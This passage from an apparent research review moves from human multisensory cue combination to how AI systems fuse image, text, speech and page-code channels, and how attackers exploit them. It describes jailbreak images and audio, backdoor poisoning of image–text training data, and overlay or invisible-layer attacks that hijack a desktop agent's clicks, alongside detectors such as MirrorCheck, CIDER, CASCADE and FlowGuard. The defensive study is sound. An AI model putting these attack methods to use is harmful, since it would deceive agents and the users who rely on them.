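The precision gain provides another test, because it should disappear when people stop combining their senses. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005), in *The combination of vision and touch depends on spatial proximity*, asked six observers to judge the distance between two parallel surfaces that they could see, feel between finger and thumb, or both. For each observer, they first found the slant of the surfaces at which sight and touch were about equally precise, which made the expected gain as large as possible. They then separated the seen surfaces from the felt ones sideways, by up to 9 cm, while keeping the distance between the two surfaces the same by sight and by touch.

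When the seen and felt surfaces were in the same place, people judged size with close to the best possible precision. The gain from combining vision and touch shrank as the surfaces moved apart, and it had essentially disappeared by about 3 cm. Gepshtein and colleagues checked that neither sense was worse away from the centre, but they could not rule out that attending to two places at once makes both estimates noisier. Either way, the observers lost useful information, because the two senses still agreed about size and averaging them would have helped.

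The experimenters had told the observers that what they saw and felt always belonged to the same object, but this did not preserve the gain. How much people combine two signals can therefore depend on where the signals are, even when people have been told that both come from the same object.

### Do people notice the disagreement?

The model can account for these experiments without a step in which people detect a conflict between their senses and then separate the signals. As the gap grows, P falls and the flash has less influence on the sound, which could happen without the person noticing a conflict. A low P implies only that there are probably two sources, not that either sense is wrong.

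The ventriloquist effect shows that people can miss a conflict, as most of Meijer and colleagues' participants did. Something similar happens with speech in the McGurk effect, where people who are played the sound "ba" with a video of a face saying "ga" often hear "da" or "ga". In *Metacognition in the audiovisual McGurk illusion*, Meijer and Noppeney (2023) played mismatched pairs like this to 14 people, along with matching pairs, sounds alone and silent videos. After each pair, participants reported which consonant they had heard, whether they thought the sound and video came from the same recording, and how confident they were in both answers.

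When participants heard a mismatched pair as "g" or "k" and judged that it came from one recording, they were about as confident in both answers as with a real "g" or "k", so their confidence showed no detectable sign of the conflict. They were also more confident about the consonant on mismatched trials overall than with the sound or the video alone. When they heard "d" or "t", however, they were less confident than for a genuine match, so they had kept some information about the conflict even though they reported a single source. Meijer and Noppeney had added noise to every sound to strengthen the illusion, which may have made the mismatch harder to sense. They cite an online study that found reduced confidence when people heard "da" or "na".

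People can miss a conflict between two cues because combining the estimates may discard the originals. Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, tested this by asking people to pick the odd one out. Suppose two cues have equal weight and both give 50 mm for an ordinary object. For the odd object, one gives 53 mm and the other 47 mm, so the average is still 50 mm. People can pick it out if they still have the separate estimates, but not if they keep only the average.

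Hillis and colleagues found that people lost the separate estimates when both cues came from vision, but kept them when one came from vision and the other from touch. However, people who keep both estimates don't necessarily notice when they conflict. Hillis and colleagues told participants to look for a difference. Ernst and Banks's participants weren't told to do so, and they reported noticing none of the conflicts between sight and touch. The McGurk results suggest that people can sometimes lose information between senses too, at least for speech.

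Illusions also differ in how well people can detect them. In the sound-induced flash illusion, extra beeps make people see extra flashes. *Metacognitive awareness in the sound-induced flash illusion* (2023) cites research in which observers could tell these illusory flashes from real ones. In the ventriloquist effect, a flash shifts where a sound seems to come from. The paper leaves open whether people could tell a shifted sound from one that really comes from that place.

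When experimenters ask people whether two signals share a source, people tend to combine the signals more if they judge that they do. Kayser and Heuer (2025), in *Perceived Multisensory Common Cause Relations Shape the Ventriloquism Effect*, had participants locate a sound that came with a flash and then say whether the two had the same source. Across two experiments, with 40 people in the analysis, the flash shifted where participants located the sound much more when they judged that the source was the same. With the clearer of the two sounds used, the shift was undetectable when they judged that the sources were different. This does not show that the judgement controls the combining, since the same noise could affect both. Asking the question after every pair may also have drawn attention to gaps between the flash and the sound that participants would otherwise have missed.

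### When the same conflict keeps returning

When the gap between two senses is repeatedly in the same direction, it is more likely to come from a fault in one of them than from random noise. People respond by *recalibrating*, or changing how they interpret a sense to shrink the gap. For example, after people repeatedly see flashes to the right of the accompanying sounds, they hear sounds further to the right even when there is no flash.

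If a large gap means that two signals come from different things, it gives no reason to recalibrate. Li, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with timing in *Precision-based causal inference modulates audiovisual temporal recalibration*. Nine people each completed nine sessions. In each session, they were exposed to 250 pairs of a sound and a picture separated by a fixed delay, which varied between sessions up to 0.7 seconds in either direction. Before and after the exposure, they judged which came first. Recalibration increased as the delay lengthened, then levelled off. The best of the six models compared used causal inference to set the size of each adjustment and allowed hearing and vision to differ in how precisely they register arrival times.

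Kayser and Heuer found a different result over a shorter period. A single pairing of a flash and a sound slightly shifted where participants then located a sound played on its own. This shift did not depend on whether they had just judged the flash and sound to have the same source. The data favoured no dependence by about 8 to 1 in the first experiment and 1,300 to 1 in the second. Kayser and Heuer suggest that recalibration depends on evidence about sources collected over many trials, which would make their result compatible with Li and colleagues'. Liu, Huang and Zeng likewise propose that causal inference controls recalibration, but say the evidence does not yet establish a direct causal link.

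Recalibration reduces disagreement between the senses but does not always reduce error. Liu, Huang and Zeng describe experiments on how people and monkeys sense their own movement from sight and balance. With feedback about the true direction, both senses shifted together to match it. Without feedback, they shifted towards each other, which removed the conflict whether or not the result was correct. When experimenters displaced young barn owls' view of the world, the map of sound positions in the owls' brains shifted to match it, even though their hearing had been right.

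Experiencing the McGurk illusion can make people surer of a mistake. In *Rapid recalibration of speech perception after experiencing the McGurk illusion* (2018), participants found it harder to tell "aba" from "ada" by ear straight after the illusion. When they misheard "aba", they were highly confident 35.8% of the time after an illusion, compared with 31.2% after a real "ada". The difference is small and only just statistically significant.

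A persistent conflict therefore becomes harder to detect. If somebody in the worked example has recalibrated by 5 degrees, the perceived gap shrinks from 10 degrees to 5, and the chance that the two signals share a cause rises from 49% to 69%, although nothing in the environment has changed.

The experimenters set the gaps in all these conflicts by a fixed or random schedule, without trying to mislead anyone, so to participants the conflicts were like accidents. The model likewise has no third hypothesis in which somebody has arranged the signals. In the worked example, the flash shifts the perceived location of the sound most when the gap is just under 10 degrees, where one cause and two are almost equally likely. A random gap would seldom have so large an effect, but somebody who wanted to mislead the observer could choose that gap every time.

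## The case for weighting channels by reliability

An agent that finds "Reservations" on the screen and "Budget Truck" in the page's code still has to act. Stopping would leave the user without the booking they want, and ordinary websites contain many unintended mismatches. Supporters of graded weighting expect most disagreement between channels to come from noise or carelessness. They think the agent should weight each channel by its reliability and act on the combined evidence, much as people combine sight and touch, usually without noticing a conflict.

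An agent can combine evidence about two labels, which can't be averaged, by adding *log-odds*. If an answer has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 0 means 50%, +2 means 88% and −2 means 12%. If two channels err independently and both answers were equally likely beforehand, their log-odds add up. Suppose the code supports "Reservations" with +2 and a blurred screenshot supports it with +1, or 73%. The sum is +3, or 95%. If the screenshot had supported the other label equally strongly, the sum would have been +1, and the agent would still choose "Reservations", but with less confidence. The weak channel affects the agent's confidence in both cases, and the agent needs no threshold for deciding when a disagreement is serious.

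Ignoring a weak channel can waste information. In *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to name a dish from a web photograph and its accompanying text. The text alone gave 86.5% accuracy and the photograph alone 64.6%, but a fixed mixture of the two reached 90.7%.

### How machines estimate reliability

The simplest method uses outside knowledge to set each channel's weight. A self-driving car, for example, can favour its camera by day and its laser scanner at night. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier pedestrian detector that weighted its ordinary and infrared cameras by how well lit the scene was. It argues that such rules often fail in conditions their designers did not foresee. Most research has instead tried to estimate reliability from each input as it arrives.

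One possible measure of reliability is the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top answer. This works only if the classifier is *calibrated*, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Many neural networks are highly confident even when they are wrong.

Another option is to have the network predict a variance along with each channel's estimate, which is the closest machine equivalent of the human rule. *MIDAS* (2026), a method for judging sentiment, converts this variance into a weight between 0 and 1, giving less weight to whatever is more uncertain than the average for that input. However, training data seldom include the true variance, and *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) warns that the substitutes used in training may not reflect how reliable the predictions are. COLD Fusion (2023), as described in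 *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026), tries to correct this by adding calibration and ranking requirements during training. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) keeps a channel's uncertainty separate from its weight in the final answer, which seems sensible because a channel can be precise but biased.

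### Trusted multi-view classification

A classifier that assigns 50% probability to each of two answers may have found no evidence for either or strong evidence for both. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method, TMC, that distinguishes these cases by counting evidence. TMC chooses among K answers in four steps.

1. For each channel, a neural network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, zero or more, for each answer k.
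2. The program calculates S = K + the sum of all eₖ. It gives each answer a belief bₖ = eₖ/S and the channel an uncertainty u = K/S. The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1.
3. To combine two channels, with b and u from the first and b′ and u′ from the second, it first measures their conflict C by multiplying each belief in the first by each belief in a different answer in the second, and adding up the products. The combined values are then
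 - belief in k = (bₖb′ₖ + bₖu′ + b′ₖu) / (1 − C)
 - uncertainty = uu′ / (1 − C)
4. It adds any further channels in the same way, converts the result back into evidence, and gives each answer the probability (eₖ + 1)/S.

Training rewards evidence for the right answer and pushes evidence for wrong answers towards zero, both in each channel and in the combination.

Suppose the page's code gives 8 units of evidence for "Reservations" and none for "Budget Truck". Then S is 10, the belief in "Reservations" is 0.8, u is 0.2, and the probability of "Reservations" is 90%. A blurred screenshot gives 2 units for "Budget Truck", so S is 4 and both the belief and u are 0.5. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Combining the two channels gives a belief of 0.67 in "Reservations" and 0.17 in "Budget Truck", with u at 0.17, and lowers the probability of "Reservations" to 75%. If the screenshot's 2 units had supported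 "Reservations", the probability would have risen to 95%.

The example also shows a weakness of this method, because the combined uncertainty is lower than either channel's even though the channels contradict each other. This happens whatever the numbers, since the formulas give combined evidence of eₖ + e′ₖ + eₖe′ₖ/K for each answer. A second channel can add evidence but never remove any, so conflict can't raise u above its value for the more certain channel. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) makes the related criticism that this way of combining evidence assumes the channels are consistent.

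Han and colleagues tested TMC on six datasets against four other methods that estimate uncertainty, each of which used only its best channel.

| Dataset | Channels | TMC accuracy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | six descriptions of the same image | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| CUB (birds) | image and text | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| PIE (faces) | three descriptions of the same image | 92.0% | 84.4% |
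| Caltech101 (objects) | two descriptions of the same image | 92.9% | 92.4% |
| Scene15 (places) | three descriptions of the same image | 67.7% | 53.0% |
| HMDB (human actions) | two descriptions of the same video | 65.3% | 59.9% |

The large gains may come more from the extra channels than from how TMC weights them. When Han and colleagues gave every method all the channels, TMC was only competitive on clean data, but it held up better than the other methods after they added random noise to half the channels. Removing any one of the three channels reduced accuracy from 92.0% to between 84.1% and 89.6% on faces, and from 67.7% to between 55.7% and 64.4% on places. Only the bird dataset pairs images with text, like a web agent's inputs, and TMC's advantage there was less than one point.

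### When varying the weights helps

Zhang, Wu and colleagues worked out when weights that change with each input should beat fixed ones. They analysed a weighted vote among classifiers that choose between two answers. Their upper bound on the expected error includes the covariance between each channel's weight and its loss, a measure of how wrong that channel is. With fixed weights, this covariance is zero. If the varying weights have the same averages as the fixed ones and tend to fall when the loss rises, the covariance is negative and the bound is lower. Lowering the upper bound does not guarantee a lower error, but the analysis shows that a good weight must fall when its channel is wrong.

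The paper's own method, quality-aware multimodal fusion (QMF), estimates uncertainty from a classifier's raw scores. During training, it also learns to give a channel less weight on inputs which that channel keeps getting wrong. On the dish dataset, QMF reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for fixed weights. With moderate noise in half the inputs, the figures were 76.0% and 68.5%. QMF's weights also correlated much more strongly with loss than TMC's measure of evidence did, at 0.74 against 0.27 under the heaviest noise.

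Varying the weights does not always help. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues classified indoor scenes from colour and depth images in the SUN RGB-D dataset, TMC was between one and two points less accurate than fixed weights at every noise level. Wei and colleagues offer two explanations. Common uncertainty estimates barely change with slight noise and still leave considerable weight on a badly corrupted channel. Trained networks also tend to underuse a channel that is hard to learn from, and an uncertainty-based weight can then reduce that channel's influence further.

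Wei and colleagues added known amounts of noise to the inputs and trained a small network to estimate how much they had added. They also removed each channel in turn, measured how much the output changed, and corrected the weights for the network's existing bias toward some channels. They tested the method on CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions, with noise in half the samples. It reached 67.5%, compared with 58.0% for QMF, 56.9% for TMC and 49.5% for fixed weights. It did equally well with a type of noise that was not used in training.

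TMC is now mainly a baseline. *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (November 2026) compares its method with TMC and eight later methods of the same type. In its results, a 2026 method that merges the channels' features before reaching any answer beats TMC on five of six datasets, by 12 points on one. Estimating each channel's reliability separately may therefore not be the best way to use several channels. One possible reason is that networks trained on different channels may not express uncertainty on the same scale, a problem that *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* (2026) raises in its title.

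### Controlling which channel a model follows

Vision-language models have no explicit channel weights to adjust, but *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for controlling which channel a model follows without retraining it. The method works on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each token draws on the others.

Pan and colleagues took ten examples in which an image and a text supported different answers. They ran the model on each example with both inputs, with the image alone and with the text alone. Then they repeated the run with both inputs, swapping in one attention head's output from the image-only run, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the image's answer. They did the same with the text-only run and the text's answer. A head's score was the smaller of the two effects, so only heads that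 could shift the answer in either direction scored high. They kept the 30 highest-scoring heads out of more than 1,000. To steer the model, they raised these heads' attention scores for tokens from the trusted channel and lowered them for tokens from the other.

The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the four models tested, gave the answer that the named channel supported. "Told" means the prompt instructed the model to use that channel.

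| Benchmark | Image: untreated | Image: told | Image: steered | Text: untreated | Text: told | Text: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCD (coloured shapes, false captions) | 93.1% | 96.3% | 100% | 6.9% | 70.5% | 100% |
| MC² (photos, contradictory descriptions) | 47.3% | 61.1% | 79.5% | 42.2% | 64.6% | 86.8% |
| CLASH (photos, short false captions) | 66.7% | 70.8% | 81.2% | 28.2% | 45.2% | 97.0% |
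| CorrelationQA (text clues, misleading images) | 20.1% | 32.5% | 46.9% | 51.2% | 50.1% | 58.9% |

Steering worked better than instructions in every case. It also worked on the other three models, though less well towards images. On MC², the four models followed the image 52% to 80% of the time when steered towards the image, and the text 81% to 87% of the time when steered towards the text. Steering 30 random heads in Qwen3-VL-8B had almost no effect.

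Even when somebody already knows which channel to trust, deleting the other can lower accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 85.4% of the MC² questions correctly with only the image, and 94.5% when it also had text that agreed with the image. With false text present, it scored 79.5% when steered towards the image. Keeping both channels therefore improves overall accuracy only if conflicts are rare enough. The test also favours the second channel, because Pan and colleagues had a language model write the correct answer into the agreeing text.

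Pan and colleagues also built a version that compares the model's predictions from each channel alone and steers more strongly the more they differ. On the 200 pairs of examples used to set its threshold, the comparison correctly identified 83% of conflicts and 74% of agreeing inputs. When conflicts were rare, this version kept most of the benefit of agreeing text and beat either channel alone, but it required extra runs of the model. It doesn't determine which channel is more reliable, so a person or another program must still name the one to trust.

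### When the wrong channel is the confident one

The main objection to reliability weighting is that an input can be wrong and still look reliable. The analysis by Zhang, Wu and colleagues requires a channel's weight to fall when the channel is wrong. Random noise often lowers the weight, because a blurred or speckled image looks unlike the training images. An attacker can avoid this drop by using a false label in large, sharp type, which looks like any other clear label, so a noise estimator would not flag it. Adversarial perturbations can also make a model confident in a particular wrong answer.

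Suppose honest text contributes log-odds of +2 for the true answer, and a manipulated image contributes −6. The sum is −4, so the agent gives the true answer a probability of less than 2%, compared with 88% from the text alone. The attacker has chosen both what the image shows and how much it counts. The same happens in TMC. If the manipulated screenshot in the earlier example gave 38 units of evidence for "Budget Truck" and the code gave 8 for "Reservations", the false answer would win with a probability of 81%, and the uncertainty would fall to 0.04.

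One remedy is to cap each channel's contribution. With a cap of 2, the image counts for −2 instead of −6, and the sum is 0. A tie is much better than a confident mistake, but the agent would still have to guess which label is right or find more evidence, and the case for weighting without an alarm was that the agent could simply act.

### Estimating reliability from outside the input

One reply is to base reliability on something the attacker's content can't change, such as a sensor's fault history, the lighting, or the source's track record. A track record can also justify a particular cap. If a channel has been wrong in 12% of comparable cases where its answer seemed certain, even its most confident answer should count for no more than ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, in log-odds.

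Comparable cases are hard to find. A channel that was wrong only 1% of the time on ordinary websites would get a cap of 4.6. In the example above, the manipulated image would then still outweigh the text, leaving the true answer with a probability of 7%. A channel's record on untampered pages is a poor guide to its reliability on a page whose author profits from deceiving the agent. Measures of image quality have a similar limitation, since they can identify a bad photograph but not false information in a clear image. The record of who supplied the information is more promising, but an agent that relies on it is already judging information by its source.

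### Bounded influence

Caps work better with more channels. If a second honest channel also gives +2, the total is 2 + 2 − 2 = +2, and the probability of the true answer returns to 88%. An attacker who controls one of three equally capped channels therefore cannot overturn the other two when both support the truth at full strength. This protection disappears if the attacker can write to two of them, as could happen when a screenshot and an accessibility tree come from the same page.

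A cap also discards genuine evidence. If a clear, genuine image gives +6 and an outdated label gives −3, the uncapped sum is +3 and the agent reaches the right answer with 95% confidence. With a cap of 2, the values become +2 and −2, which is another tie. Lowering the cap on one suspicious channel protects against attacks on that channel but makes the agent more dependent on the others.

The survey of robot safety by Li, Zheng and colleagues covers MMCert, a defense with a similar aim. MMCert guarantees a minimum level of performance when an attacker can alter only a limited part of each channel. This helps against small changes, but it would not cover an attacker who replaces the whole screenshot.

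### Training against attacks on several channels

The remaining reply is to make the channels harder to manipulate. In *adversarial training*, developers generate attacks as a model learns and teach it to answer correctly despite them. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tests this on systems that detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists with a camera and a laser scanner.

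Before any such training, combining the sensors improved detection. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two combined systems scored 0.361 and 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for the scanner alone. The combined systems were also usually more robust when an attacker targeted one sensor.

Training against attacks on one sensor often made the systems weaker against attacks on the other. Training on attacks that altered the whole camera image did the most damage. It made the systems much more vulnerable to attacks on the scanner, cut the better system's score on unaltered data from 0.361 to 0.200, and sometimes even reduced robustness to attacks on the camera itself. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to overfitting. After training, one system drew a box that contained a car but was too large to show where the car's edges were.

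Training against attacks on both sensors at once avoided much of this harm but improved robustness only slightly, and in some tests the systems still did worse than without this training. Training worked better with attacks confined to the area around each car than with attacks on the whole image. The main tests used only 202 scenes, though Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second driving dataset.

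Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) obtained larger gains in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* by accounting for each channel's vulnerability. During training, they measured how steeply the model's error rose as each channel's features changed, and penalized steep rises. In a sentiment test with video, sound and text, a strong attack reduced an undefended model to 0% accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack to 55.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 68.5%. On a test with images and sounds of digits, the best result against the same attack was only 11.1%.

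These attacks changed the features computed from each input, not the video, sound or text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also attacked the inputs directly on the sentiment test, where accuracy ranged from 9.6% to 53.7% across the four training schemes they had combined with their penalty. One variant scored 75.8% under the feature attack but about 7% under the input attack. Robustness to the kind of attack used in training can therefore disappear under a different kind. Both studies tested only limited numerical changes to genuine data, so they provide little evidence about how models handle a clearly printed false label.

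## The case for treating disagreement as a warning

Adversarial training helps mainly against the kinds of attack that developers have thought of. Supporters of consistency checks would instead leave the model unchanged and monitor how its channels relate to each other. They argue that an attacker who alters one channel leaves the others intact, so the others still hold evidence of what the altered one should have shown. A detector can also learn how channels normally relate from unaltered inputs alone, so its developers need no examples of attacks. A new kind of attack can then stand out because it is unusual.

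In the earlier button example, the tree's estimate of 400 pixels had a σ of 2 and the screenshot's estimate of 412 had a σ of 4. If neither source has been tampered with and their errors are independent, the gap between the estimates has a variance of 4 + 16 = 20, or a σ of about 4.5 pixels. Noise alone would produce a gap of 12 pixels or more about 0.7% of the time. An agent that raises an alarm only above three σ, or 13.4 pixels, would not flag this gap. A screenshot reading of 600 would set off the alarm, and the agent would not need to know how an attacker might have caused it.

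Photos, captions and recordings have no published σ, so researchers have looked for things to compare whose relationship is stable when inputs are genuine but changes under attack.

### An image and a copy of it

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, look for small perturbations that make a VLM misdescribe a picture. Their method has four steps.

1. The VLM writes a caption for the input image.
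2. A text-to-image generator draws a new picture from that caption.
3. An image encoder turns both pictures into embeddings, and the program calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, the program flags the image.

If a perturbation makes the model describe a dog as a ship, the generator draws a ship, which looks nothing like the input. In one set of tests with the captioning model UniDiffuser, the average similarity between the input and the generated image was 0.72 for clean images and 0.50 for attacked ones.

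Comparing the image with its caption directly is simpler than MirrorCheck but less accurate. Fares and colleagues cite evidence that models which embed images and text together treat a sentence much like a bag of words. In their tests, direct comparison was right only 51% to 62% of the time across twelve combinations of model and attack, where guessing would give 50%. A vote among five VLMs did little better, at 57% to 70%. The version of MirrorCheck that picks its generator and encoders at random scored between 67% and 99%, and did worst with MiniGPT-4, where clean and attacked images had similar scores. The full process takes about 15 seconds per image. Using fewer drawing steps cuts this to 1.2 seconds but makes detection slightly worse.

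MirrorCheck does not fully remove the need for example attacks. Its threshold is the value that best separates clean images from attacked ones, so setting it requires attacked images.

*Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) deals with *jailbreaks*, attacks that get a model to give answers it has learned to refuse. The attacker adjusts an image's pixels until the model answers a harmful request sent with it. Xu and colleagues found that the embeddings of these images are closer to that of the harmful request than the embeddings of ordinary photos are. The sign of attack is therefore too much agreement between image and text. But similarity varied so much between requests that no fixed threshold worked.

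Their detector, CIDER, measures a change instead. It removes noise from the image in 350 small steps and checks after every 50 whether

similarity(text, original image) − similarity(text, denoised image) > τ

An ordinary photo's similarity to the text hardly changes, while an attack image's similarity drops. Xu and colleagues set the threshold τ so that 95% of clean images pass. CIDER then caught 80% of attacks in the main test and 94% of attacks produced by a different method. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4, but performance on ordinary tasks also fell considerably.

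### Speech and its transcript

Checks on speech began as a response to attacks in which a barely audible change to a recording makes a speech recogniser output a sentence of the attacker's choice. *WaveGuard* (2021) transforms the recording, transcribes both versions and flags the recording if the transcripts differ significantly. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares transcripts of one recording from several recognisers with different designs and training data. The idea comes from multiversion programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that the versions are unlikely to share a bug. An attack on one recogniser rarely fooled the others, and the comparison detected attacks with 99.88% accuracy. The paper warned that later attacks might fool several recognisers at once.

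Newer audio models process the sound itself, so an attacker can keep the words and change how they sound. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 7.1% across ten open models when a harmful request was simply spoken aloud. The rate rose to 45.8% when attackers searched through many acoustic versions of the same request. The transcripts of these versions should be much alike, so comparing them would reveal little. Filtering the input with a guard model lowered the average success rate over all attacks only from 24.5% to 16.5%, and the guard was weaker against changes to the sound.

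*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a model's response to a recording with its response to the transcript. The comparison could expose an attack that works through the sound alone, but it is untested and would require running the model several times for every input.

### Pictures and captions in training data

Some attacks happen before anybody uses the model. Developers train image–text models on millions of captioned pictures from the web, and an attacker can add some with a small visual trigger and a false caption, such as a deer captioned "An image of cat". The model learns to associate the trigger with cats, so the attacker can later make it mistake any picture for a cat by adding the trigger. Researchers call this a *backdoor*.

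The obvious defense is to discard pairs in which the picture and caption match poorly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, found that the similarity scores of honest and poisoned pairs overlap substantially. Their method, CASCADE, therefore compares each caption with one that would suit the picture. A captioning model turns the picture's embedding x into a text embedding t̂, which stands in for a fitting caption. If the actual caption has embedding t, the pair's score is

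Δ = |similarity(x, t̂) − similarity(x, t)|

Suppose a clean picture has a similarity of 0.20 to the generated caption and 0.18 to its actual caption, perhaps because it is hard to describe. For a poisoned picture, the values are 0.32 and 0.19. The clean pair looks slightly worse if we compare only the actual captions, but Δ, the difference between the two similarities, is 0.02 for the clean pair and 0.13 for the poisoned one.

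CASCADE treats the 100 pairs with the highest Δ as poisoned, accepts pairs that clearly belong to the low-scoring group, and leaves the rest for a second stage that uses only the captions. Poisoned captions resemble one another because they all name the attacker's target, so CASCADE measures how well each undecided caption fits with the 100 suspect captions. If n of the suspect captions fit no better than the undecided one, its p-value is (1 + n)/101. A caption that fits worse than all 100 gets a p-value of about 1%, and CASCADE accepts it as clean if the limit is, say, 5%. With that limit, the second stage should accept no more than 5% of poisoned captions on average, provided they come from the same distribution as the suspect captions.

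Chen and colleagues tested nine backdoor attacks that poisoned 0.5% of the training pairs. To catch every poisoned pair, CASCADE had to flag 5.8% of clean pairs on average, compared with 45.8% for plain similarity. Its AUROC was 0.987. In a model trained on the remaining data, the backdoors worked 0.12% of the time, down from 80.4%. The model's accuracy on ordinary images was 58.2%, close to the 59.7% it reached when trained on clean data.

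These results depend heavily on the second stage. With the first stage alone, attacks still succeeded 14% of the time, and one called BadCLIP succeeded 89% of the time. The first stage also accepted so few pairs that accuracy fell to 30%. Mismatch between picture and caption was therefore a useful first clue, but CASCADE also needed the resemblance among poisoned captions. An agent looking at a single web page has no large collection of similar attacks to compare it with. It also loses more by discarding the page than a developer loses by discarding one training example in twenty.

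### The same screen a few seconds later

A desktop agent takes a screenshot, spends some time choosing an action and then clicks. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured this delay for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks and found that it averaged 6.5 seconds, with a range of 3.2 to 13.2. A malicious program on the same computer can change what is under the pointer during this delay. In one of Xu's attacks, the agent saw a normal order form and decided to click "Place Order". One second after the screenshot, a hidden window appeared over the button with a label such as "Confirm Transfer $9,999". The click landed on that window in all 45 trials.

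Xu's defense takes a second screenshot just before the click and makes three comparisons.

- It compares the 160 by 160 pixels around the target in the two screenshots, and cancels the click if their structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, is below 0.92.
- It compares the rest of the screen, and cancels if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
- It compares the lists of open windows, and cancels if a new window has a word such as "alert" or "security" in its title.

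The defense added less than 0.1 seconds and cancelled the click in all 180 trials with an overlay or a swapped window. Only the comparison around the target caught the swapped window, which had been on the list of windows from the start. Only the comparison of the rest of the screen caught a small banner in the corner. The defense raised no false alarms in 30 honest trials, though a sample that small is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 10%.

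The defense almost completely failed against a change to the page's code. Xu covered the order form with a transparent layer that caught the agent's click and sent the form to the attacker. Because the layer was invisible, the two screenshots looked the same. The defense raised one alarm in 45 trials, and an unrelated browser animation caused it. The three existing comparisons detect only changes on the screen and in the list of windows. Xu recommends adding a check of the page's code.

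### FlowGuard: three runs of the same model

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) compares how a model responds to its inputs separately and together. The paper's detector, FlowGuard, runs the model three times and records the model's probability for every possible first token of its answer.

1. With the user's text alone, the probabilities are Pₜ.
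2. With the image and a neutral prompt, "Describe this image", they are Pᵥ.
3. With the user's text and the image together, they are Pₜᵥ.

The first token is informative because a model often begins to comply or refuse there. Using the first ten tokens raised the AUROC by only 0.006 and took ten times as long.

FlowGuard calculates four features from these probabilities. The *entropy* H measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one token is certain and 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(P‖Q) measures how poorly Q predicts tokens that follow P. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* JSD is symmetric and measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap.

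- **Visual uniqueness**, Uᵥ = KL(Pₜᵥ‖Pₜ), is high when adding the image moves the answer far from what the text alone suggested.
- **Text uniqueness**, Uₜ = KL(Pₜᵥ‖Pᵥ), is high when adding the text moves the answer far from what the image alone suggested.
- **Redundancy**, R = 1 − JSD(Pₜ‖Pᵥ), measures how far the text-only and image-only answers agree.
- **Synergy**, S = (H(Pₜ) + H(Pᵥ))/2 − H(Pₜᵥ), measures how much uncertainty falls when the model has both inputs. It is negative if uncertainty rises.

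Suppose only four tokens can begin an answer. For an ordinary question about a photo, the text alone gives each token a probability of 25%. The image alone gives 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, and the two together give 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. For an attack, the text alone and the image alone both give 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, but the two together give each token 25%. The features are as follows, in bits except for R:

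| Feature | Ordinary question | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Visual uniqueness, Uᵥ | 1.15 | 0.74 |
| Text uniqueness, Uₜ | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Redundancy, R | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Synergy, S | 0.89 | −0.53 |

In this invented attack, the text and the image agree perfectly, and only the loss of certainty gives the attack away.

FlowGuard detects abnormal combinations with an *isolation forest*, a collection of 100 random decision trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature and a random cut-off and splits the examples in two, until every example is on its own. Unusual examples take fewer splits to isolate. If h is an example's average number of splits across the trees and c is the number expected for a random example, its anomaly score is 2^(−h/c). FlowGuard blocks the answer when the score exceeds 0.5, which happens when h is less than c.

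Yeon and colleagues trained the isolation forest on 10,000 everyday questions about photos, with no attacks, though about 2,000 would have been enough. They also tested the defenders' claim that examples of attacks are unnecessary. They trained a neural network on the same four features, using labelled attacks from one collection. Its AUROC was 0.98 on that collection but only 0.61 and 0.56 on two others, while the isolation forest scored 0.92, 0.88 and 0.89 on the same three. Two other detectors trained only on inputs without attacks scored between 0.55 and 0.79, so leaving attacks out of the training data is not enough to make a detector general.

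### How well FlowGuard detects jailbreaks

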